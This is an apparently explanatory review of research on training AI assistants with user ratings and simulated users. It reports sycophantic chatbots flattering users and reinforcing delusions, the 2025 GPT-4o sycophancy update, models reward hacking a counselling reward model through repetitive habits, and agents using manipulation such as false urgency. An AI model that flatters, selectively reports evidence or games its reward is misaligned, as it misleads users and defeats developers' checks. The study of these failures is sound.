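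People can recognize sycophancy when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than others. Bo and colleagues didn't mention sycophancy before asking what had differed, and their agreeable chatbot endorsed technical ideas, which is harder to spot than flattery. Users clicking an ordinary thumbs-up button aren't asked about sycophancy either, and those who notice it may not mind.

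### A preference for agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. But a sycophantic conversation doesn't always distort people's judgement. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

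In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed everyday tasks with one of four versions of an assistant.

| Average rating | Objective version | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | 3.66 | 4.47 (strongly sycophantic) |
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | 4.41 (ordinary) |
| Trust | 3.73 | 4.26 (ordinary) |

The ordinary assistant's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the two sycophantic versions, so people seem to have disliked the objective assistant more than they enjoyed flattery. Their odds of becoming less confident were also about five times as high with the objective assistant as with the ordinary one, though the estimate is imprecise. Losing confidence is an improvement for someone who was too sure, but if it feels unpleasant, an assistant that causes it will tend to lose approval.

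Tone can have a similar effect on accuracy. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six hard factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Some saw neutral answers, and others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!". People agreed with wrong answers more often when the tone was warm, even though they could check elsewhere and a web search was one click away. Some participants checked regardless of the answer, while others never did. Consulting another AI source was associated with higher accuracy, but ordinary web searching was not.

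### Satisfaction with unfinished work

Users can be satisfied with an assistant that fails at its task, as well as with one that gets facts wrong. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people independently rated 150 transcripts from τ², a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks for simulated users. Their satisfaction ratings were essentially unrelated to whether the agent had completed the task. When the researchers made one agent progressively worse, its success rate collapsed while satisfaction stayed flat. One transcript stopped halfway through the task and scored zero for success, but people gave it 4.6 out of 7, the highest rating of any of the degraded versions.

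Two language models predicted people's satisfaction about as well as other people did, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83, compared with 0.85 between humans. So a reward model could learn to predict approval almost perfectly without learning anything about whether the task succeeded. However, the raters were reading someone else's conversation, and a customer who later found that a booking didn't exist would probably have been less satisfied.

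Learners may also mistake an easy conversation for a useful one. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) examined student chats with a satisfaction rating for each reply and found no correlation between those ratings and how well the conversation served learning. Of ten recent papers that tested educational AI on real students, nine relied on satisfaction surveys and students' own estimates of what they had learned.

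### How agreement can mislead a rational user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that careful reasoning is not enough to protect users from these failures. They model a user who wants to know which of two claims is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she changes her confidence exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source.

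In each round, the user states an opinion at random, in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the true claim, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully, whereas a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make it up. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial.

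Suppose that vaccines are in fact safe, and that the user starts at 50% and says she thinks they are dangerous. The sycophantic chatbot reports evidence of danger. She would expect such a report 60% of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 40% of the time if they were safe, so her new confidence that they are dangerous is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.60.$$

She is now more likely to repeat the opinion in the second round. If she does, the chatbot supports it again and her confidence becomes

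$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.6}{0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4} \approx 0.69.$$

If she instead says that vaccines are safe, the chatbot supports that, and she returns to 50%. Each report multiplies the odds by 1.5 for or against the false claim, so she passes 99% confidence in it once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it. She reasons correctly at every step from her assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

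Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the false claim. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. It happened significantly more often when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half the conversations when all of them were. In the other half, the user became just as sure of the truth. The chatbot had always agreed with users in both groups, so one could hardly tell the groups apart by their satisfaction ratings.

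Stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence made false certainty less common in the simulations but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which true evidence to mention. When vaccines are safe, it can report evidence of danger in $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of rounds, since at least one of the two pieces will suggest danger that often. An impartial chatbot would report such evidence in only 40%. A judge who checked each reply for false statements would not detect this selection.

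Warning the user helped more. She then worked out from the replies how sycophantic the chatbot was and discounted what it told her. False certainty became much rarer, but it was still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above that, the pattern was easier to detect and the risk declined. Some risk remained even with both remedies together. A chatbot limited to true statements misled a warned user more than one that could make things up, probably because selective truths make sycophancy harder to detect.

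The model shows that agreement can be enough to produce false certainty, but not how often this happens, because its user never consults anyone else and returns to the same question up to 100 times. The simulations also assume a sycophantic chatbot, so they don't test whether training on ratings would produce one.

### Feedback loops in real conversations

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for such loops in 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people whose conversations with them had involved delusions. A language model labelled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each of these messages raised the odds of another later, and how quickly the effect faded.

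| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Turns until it halves | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

An increase of 1.09 in the log-odds roughly triples the odds. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on them was weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest in total. Sycophancy explains why a chatbot takes up a user's delusion, but the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did much to keep the delusion going. The models that got lost in Laban and colleagues' conversations similarly built on their own mistakes. Ratings could reinforce this tendency if users dislike an assistant that contradicts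 itself.

The analysis fitted the data much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. However, the order of messages can't prove that one caused another. Many of the 19 people came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so their conversations can show how a delusion persists once it has started, but not how common such delusions are. The data also didn't include ratings, so we need other evidence to tell whether users approve of such conversations.

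### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of user approval misleading a developer is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

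The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the problem. Because the update also changed other things, including how the model used memory and recent data, it is unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

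Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. Because users' approval had also helped train the model, it wasn't an independent check on the results of that training.

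In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if users tire of flattery or discover they got bad advice. It wouldn't help someone who stays satisfied with a false belief, and rewarding later approval can create its own incentive to influence users. In its longer account, OpenAI promised more direct remedies, such as testing for sycophancy and letting concerns about a model's behaviour block its release even when trial users like the model.

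### What users rate highly

*Who's in Charge?* compares ratings with signs of harm on a much larger scale. Its four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. The researchers then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

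Interactions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average when they carried a moderate or severe risk that the user would form false beliefs, hand over a value judgement, or hand over a personal decision or action, such as what to write to a partner.

Where the transcripts suggested that harm had actually occurred, the share of thumbs-up was still above average if users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average if they had acted against their own values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. In a sample of about 50 cases of false belief, most users still held the belief, but people who had sent messages written by the assistant often regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users can mark an assistant down for harm they recognize, but someone who holds a false belief doesn't realize it is false.

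The comparison has several weaknesses. People choose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The classifier also made mistakes, and it identified harmful actions partly by the user's regret, which would lower the rating anyway. Even so, if users generally noticed and disliked these risks, the risky interactions should have had below-average ratings.

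In the same study, the preference model that picked among Claude's replies did not change the share of risky replies much, so it did not simply copy this pattern. This may be because it had learned to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness.

### When approval is a fair guide

Suppose a rater compares a correct reply with a wrong but more pleasing one. Let $d$ be the chance that they notice the error, in which case they choose the correct reply, and let $q$ be the chance that they choose the pleasing one if they don't notice. The correct reply wins with probability

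$$1 - q(1-d), \qquad \text{which exceeds } \tfrac12 \text{ when } d > 1 - \frac{1}{2q}.$$

If raters notice more than half of the errors, the correct reply wins most comparisons, no matter how pleasing the wrong one is. If they notice fewer, the outcome depends on how much they like the wrong reply.

In the first column of Wen and colleagues' results, people did not approve 59% of wrong answers before the model was trained and 35% after. These figures come from judgements of single answers, but they can serve as rough values of $d$. With $q = 0.8$, the correct reply would win 67% of comparisons before training and 48% after. With the same raters and instructions, approval would have gone from a fair guide to a misleading one. A developer therefore can't check once that ratings are reliable and then train on them indefinitely.

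Approval works best when users see the result before rating it, as when they run a program they asked for. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), users' satisfaction with coding agents depended more on the choice of language model than on changes to how the agents worked. The researchers conclude that users care more about the quality of the finished work than about the process. Even for coding agents, ratings didn't always agree with benchmarks.

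For approval to track correctness, raters must have checked the result themselves; it is not enough that someone could have. Wen and colleagues' programs had full sets of tests, and every task in τ² had a verifiable result, but the raters saw neither. A user who can judge whether a program runs may still be a poor judge of whether it is secure. People can reliably say whether an assistant followed their instructions on tone or length, because their own wishes are the standard.

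Conditions are much worse when someone asks about an unfamiliar subject, wants support for something they already believe, or won't see the consequences for months. In these cases $d$ is low and agreement is pleasant, so $q$ is likely to be high. The formula also understates the problem, because it assumes everyone who notices an error prefers the correction. The student who called the corrective chatbot unreliable shows that a user can see the correct answer and still reject it.

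Negative ratings may be more useful than positive ones. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, whereas a thumbs-up can mean that the reply was right or only that the user liked it. A developer could investigate complaints and give praise less weight in training. To check whether high ratings still indicate correct replies, the developer could have experts with plenty of time review a random sample of highly rated replies at each stage of training. A rising share of errors in those samples would mean that the model is learning to please people faster than it is learning to be right.

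## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Most methods that train an assistant on more than its next reply use a user simulator instead of real users. If people behave differently from the simulator, the assistant can get better at talking to it without becoming more useful. This happened when Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a prompted simulator. People liked the result no better than the untrained version.

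### Why developers simulate users

Training takes more conversations than people could reasonably supply. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model for 200 steps with 512 samples at each step, or about 100,000 in all. If each sample took a patient five minutes, a single run would need about 8,500 hours. Those patients would also be talking to a half-trained model, which could harm someone in distress. CollabLLM and REFUEL also depend on returning to an earlier point in a conversation to try a different reply. A program can do this with a simulated user, but a real person would remember the first reply.

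A simulator doesn't have to pass for a person. Training compares replies, so simulated users mainly need to respond to the difference between two replies as real users would. Let $V_{\text{real}}(y)$ and $V_{\text{sim}}(y)$ be the average result of a conversation after reply $y$ with real and simulated users. Training favours the right reply when

$$V_{\text{sim}}(y_1) - V_{\text{sim}}(y_2) \quad\text{and}\quad V_{\text{real}}(y_1) - V_{\text{real}}(y_2)$$

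have the same sign. Suppose that real users get what they want 50% of the time after a direct answer and 80% of the time after a clarifying question. A simulator that is ten points too generous in both cases gives 60% and 90%, and still rewards the question. A simulator that states every detail in its opening message might give 90% in both cases, and then even a tiny penalty for the extra turn would teach the assistant never to ask.

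The condition also has to keep holding as the assistant changes, because training reinforces whatever replies score well with the simulator, including replies unlike any the developer checked.

### Prompted role-players

The most common simulator is a general-purpose assistant instructed to play a user with a certain goal, as in CollabLLM. It costs little to run and needs no human data, but its training has made it helpful and explicit, which real users often aren't.

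Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between simulated and real users most thoroughly, in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play airline or retail customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 simulators do the same tasks with the same customer-service agent.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
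| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

If people do something at rate $h$ and a simulator does it at rate $m$, the simulator's score for that behaviour is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(m,h)}{m+h}.$$

GPT-4o's politeness therefore scores 48. The overall index averages four scores for behaviour, one for how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people, and one for how closely the simulator's ratings match people's. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside OpenAI's models, more capable models were not reliably more realistic customers.

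The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers also tended to rate the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, though it slightly underrated whether the agent had finished the task. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect their findings, some behaviours became more realistic, but the simulator's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The human data is imperfect too, because the participants followed a script and had no flight or money of their own at stake.

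An average can hide differences between groups of users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English.

Simulators can also know too much to imitate real users well. Huang's *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) used 1,777 real conversations in which an assistant had either challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and had simulators write the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, one of the simulators, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, and its objections depended much more than real users' did on whether the assistant was right.

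| Pushback when a language model judged the assistant | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Right to challenge the user | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Wrong to challenge the user | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Right to endorse the user's view | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Wrong to endorse the user's view | 12.2% | 58.1% |

When the assistant endorsed a mistaken belief that Luna was supposed to hold, Luna often disputed it. An assistant trained with this simulator would meet resistance when it flattered a mistaken user, but a real user would usually not object. Simulation could therefore make users' reactions look like a better guide to the truth than they are. Not every simulator had this fault. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded to being challenged about as much as people did, though they pushed back far too often overall.

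Some role-players have the opposite weakness and give in too easily. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested simulators against agents that used tactics such as false urgency. On a vulnerability measure where lower is better, a prompted Qwen3-8B scored 86.4, and their own 32-billion-parameter simulator scored 4.5. An assistant trained with the prompted Qwen3-8B would earn unusually high rewards for manipulation. But greater resistance isn't necessarily more realistic. Real people sometimes fall for false urgency, so a simulator that never did could hide the harm such tactics cause.

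### Simulators trained on real messages, and weaker models

A developer can instead train a model to predict what real users wrote next. Like real users, these simulators are vaguer and volunteer less information, but they can fail to stay in the user's role. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' test, UserLM-8B sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer-service agent, and it scored only 62.0 on the index.

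Agents also succeed less often with these simulators. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) takes this as a sign that realistic users expose weaknesses that cooperative ones don't. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often with specialized simulators than with people, and attributed this to the simulators' difficulty following complex instructions. A simulator that lowers agents' success may therefore be realistic or just bad at following instructions, and only a comparison with people can show which.

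Another option is to simulate the user with a small model that makes its own mistakes. This is attractive for tutoring because the model doesn't have to role-play being unable to solve the problem. Macina and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model as the student in their masked transfer test. But a small model won't necessarily make the same mistakes as a child, and it may improve just by getting another chance to reason through the problem.

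An agent's success rate can depend heavily on which model plays the customer. In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82% to 84% of the time when leading models played the customer, but about 48% of the time when two small Qwen models did. The paper gives 63.6% as the rate with people, the same figure that Zhou, Sun and colleagues reported for an older agent, GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* took its figure from that study, GPT-5.5 would probably do better than 63.6% with people, so the results with small models would be even further from the rate with people and those with leading models closer to it.

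### Simulated students and real tutoring

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students with real middle-school students in online mathematics tutoring. They gave each simulator a real conversation up to some point and compared its next message with the student's actual one. They adapted the prompt for GPT-4.1 from a tutoring study by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues.

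| Match with the real student's message | GPT-4.1, prompted | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | The same, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of message | 50.0% | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| Right or wrong, as the student was | 59.3% | 56.7% | 57.6% |
| Same error, when the student made one | 2.2% | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| Similar change in estimated knowledge (out of 100) | 80.8 | 87.7 | 87.9 |

Training simulated students on real students' messages improved most measures, including wording. It didn't help predict whether the student would be right, and even the best model reproduced the student's error only 8.2% of the time. DPO rewarded the average of seven measures, which improved even though the match on errors got worse. This is a serious drawback for training a tutor, which has to learn to deal with errors.

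Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues compared the simulators with one recorded message each time. This is a strict test, because the same student might have made a different mistake on another day. The error scores therefore don't show how many of the simulated mistakes that differed from the recorded ones were plausible.

Yang and colleagues built StudentSim, a simulator, to match individual learners. They first train a 4-billion-parameter model on many students' records and then adapt a copy to each student. They measure fidelity, or how well the simulator matches a student's own answers, and responsiveness, or how often it reaches the correct answer after a tutor's guidance.

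| | Chess | English writing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, StudentSim | 51.5% | 56.2% | 63.8% |
| Fidelity, GPT-5.4 prompted | 23.2% | 51.4% | 61.2% |
| Responsiveness, StudentSim | 90.7% | 64.2% | 91.8% |
| Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 prompted | 71.9% | 59.5% | 71.0% |

The fidelity gain is large in chess and small elsewhere. High responsiveness doesn't show that the simulator learns as a real student would. For chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance afterwards, and a chess engine or answer key supplied the "corrected" response. There is no record of how the real students would have responded to the guidance. A simulator that finds the best move 91% of the time after a few hints may learn much faster than the player it represents.

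In Yang and colleagues' chess experiment, the tutor trained with StudentSim made fewer misleading errors than the one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student or the one with no reinforcement learning. In 74 blind assessments, players also rated the StudentSim-trained tutor's teaching quality higher, at 3.31 out of 5, compared with 3.08 and 2.99 for the other two. The scores for how well each tutor suited a student who prefers guiding questions were 3.93, 2.42 and 2.80, in the same order.

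The StudentSim tutor's biggest gains were in accuracy about the board and teaching style, which its reward included as two extra scores. Teaching quality, which neither score measured directly, improved least. The tutor trained with the general simulator from the first stage, not with the copies of individual players. So the experiment shows that a reward built on a trained simulator can be useful, but not that fidelity to individual students caused the improvement. Giving the GPT-5.4 version the same two scores would make the test fairer.

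### Whether better simulators train better assistants

Suh and colleagues changed only the simulator, so they isolate its effect more cleanly. They tried three role-players and one simulator trained on real users' messages. The last two columns show a judge's score out of 100 for each assistant when it talked to a particular simulator.

| Simulator used in training | Wins over the untrained assistant on WildBench | Score with the basic role-player | Score with the simulator trained on real messages |
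|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-player after a real opening message | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-player with varied personas | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Trained on real messages | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

A developer who tested only with the basic role-player would have thought the four assistants were about equally good. Using a larger model as the role-player didn't help significantly, but enlarging the trained simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 67.9% to 75.0%. People preferred the assistant trained with real users' messages to the one trained with the basic role-player in 57.3% of choices. The benefit was largest in creative writing and absent in mathematics and coding, where success depends less on following the user's wishes.

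Phan and colleagues report a similar pattern for agents. Training agents with their simulator instead of GPT-5.5 raised the average score across nine other simulators from 26.1 to 29.5, but no people took part.

### When the reward model is the weak point

Even a perfectly realistic simulated user wouldn't correct flaws in how replies are scored. Baldo and colleagues used a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences between counselling replies. In their multi-turn experiment, a DeepSeek model played the patient, the counselling model wrote up to four replies, and the reward was the replies' average score. They checked quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations. The reward model's score kept rising, while the MindEval score rose at first and then fell.

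Training on single replies had also produced repetitive habits, with the share of replies beginning with "Okay" growing from almost none to about 60%. Some of the same habits, such as asking several questions at once, still emerged in training on longer conversations, where the reward model could detect a habit repeating and so might have discouraged it.

Their remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties as training goes on. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent samples with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one description to a list, and a smaller model checks every new reply against that list. The reward for a single reply becomes

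$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y),$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $B_t$ is the current list, $h_j$ is 1 if the reply shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A reply that scores 1.6 but shows two listed habits ends up with 0.6, below a plain reply that scores 0.9. In a multi-turn conversation, each habit counts once however often it appears. The program removes a habit from the list when no sampled reply shows it any more.

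In single-reply training without penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.39. With penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. In multi-turn training, the score stayed high with penalties, though Baldo and colleagues show the multi-turn results only as curves.

Adding about 15,000 examples of the discovered habits to the reward model's training data didn't fix the underlying weakness. The model's accuracy on test preferences hardly changed (78.6% against 78.5%), and the policy found mostly different habits to exploit. Dynalize can act only after a habit has appeared, and the most common habits never quite disappeared. It would probably miss harms that don't show up as a pattern in the text, such as a patient's growing dependence over several weeks. The experiment also averaged scores for individual replies, so it doesn't show how well a reward for the outcome of the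 whole conversation would have worked.

### Learning from real conversations

Developers could avoid simulation by training on past conversations, with users' corrections, repeated requests and thanks as the training signal. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), whom Huang cites, describe this feedback as helpful for understanding users but noisy as a learning signal.

Huang's figures show that pushback is biased as well as noisy. Real users pushed back 19.3% of the time when the assistant was right to challenge them, but 12.2% of the time when it endorsed a mistaken belief. If a developer penalized replies that drew pushback, correcting users would score worse than agreeing with their mistakes. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the conversations differed in other ways and language models supplied the labels. In a smaller sample labelled by another model, the rate of pushback against correct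 challenges was 13.8%.

Many users also leave without comment, and in Huang's data they did so slightly more often after a challenge. Someone who leaves may be satisfied, annoyed or misinformed. The record shows how the user reacted to one reply but not how they would have reacted to another. It may also come from conversations with a much older assistant.

The most useful conversations are often the most private. Baldo and colleagues trained on real counselling conversations, which they anonymized and won't release. This protects the patients, but it means other researchers can't check the data. Suh and colleagues limited their user study to writing tasks partly to keep personal information out of it.

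Volunteers can provide some of the information that logs leave out. Phan and colleagues trained their simulator partly on ThoughtTrace, a collection in which users explain why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from a real conversation and simulating only a few more turns, so the simulator has less time to drift away from how people behave.

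### Checks before trusting the reward

Existing tests of simulators miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulators, such as approving broken work, pursuing a different goal and favouring one agent. Three sets of tests each detected five or six of them. The behavioural index from Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a simulator is sound.

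Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built a set of tests that detected all ten faults, though they designed the tests with these faults in mind. The tests check whether simulated users rank agents as real users do, behave like real users as a group, and individually keep to the goal, requirements and manner of the person they represent. None of the six simulators tested was best at all three. MIMESIS, which had beaten leading models in tests run by its makers, came last overall, perhaps partly because it saw only the agent's messages in tasks that also involved files.

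In one case, a user asked for a logo and banner. One agent delivered the images and another delivered only instructions for making them, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". Training on that reaction would reward an agent as much for the instructions as for the images. Developers can test for this problem by giving a simulator pairs of replies that real users are known to treat differently and checking that its reactions differ in the same direction.

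A simulator can pass on average and still produce unreliable individual conversations. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues set their best measure for individual conversations to let through only 5% of the faulty ones, but at that setting it also rejected 90% of the sound ones. Errors can also cancel out. Their simulator's conversations usually ran longer than those of real users, so cutting them short made them look more realistic.

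Before relying on a simulator, a developer should test it on human conversations that weren't used to build it, and test the trained assistant with simulators that weren't used in its training. Agreement among simulators isn't enough, because they may share the same errors. *Wrong Together* (2026) examines this possibility using survey answers from different countries. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to see whether the main conclusions hold.

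When an assistant is trained with a simulator, people need to try it after it has adapted to the simulator. This doesn't require a huge study. Suh and colleagues had at least 90 people compare each pair of assistants over five or more turns, which gave a margin of error of about four percentage points. A developer could repeat such a comparison at several stages of training and return to an earlier version if people stop preferring the newer versions while the simulated reward keeps rising.
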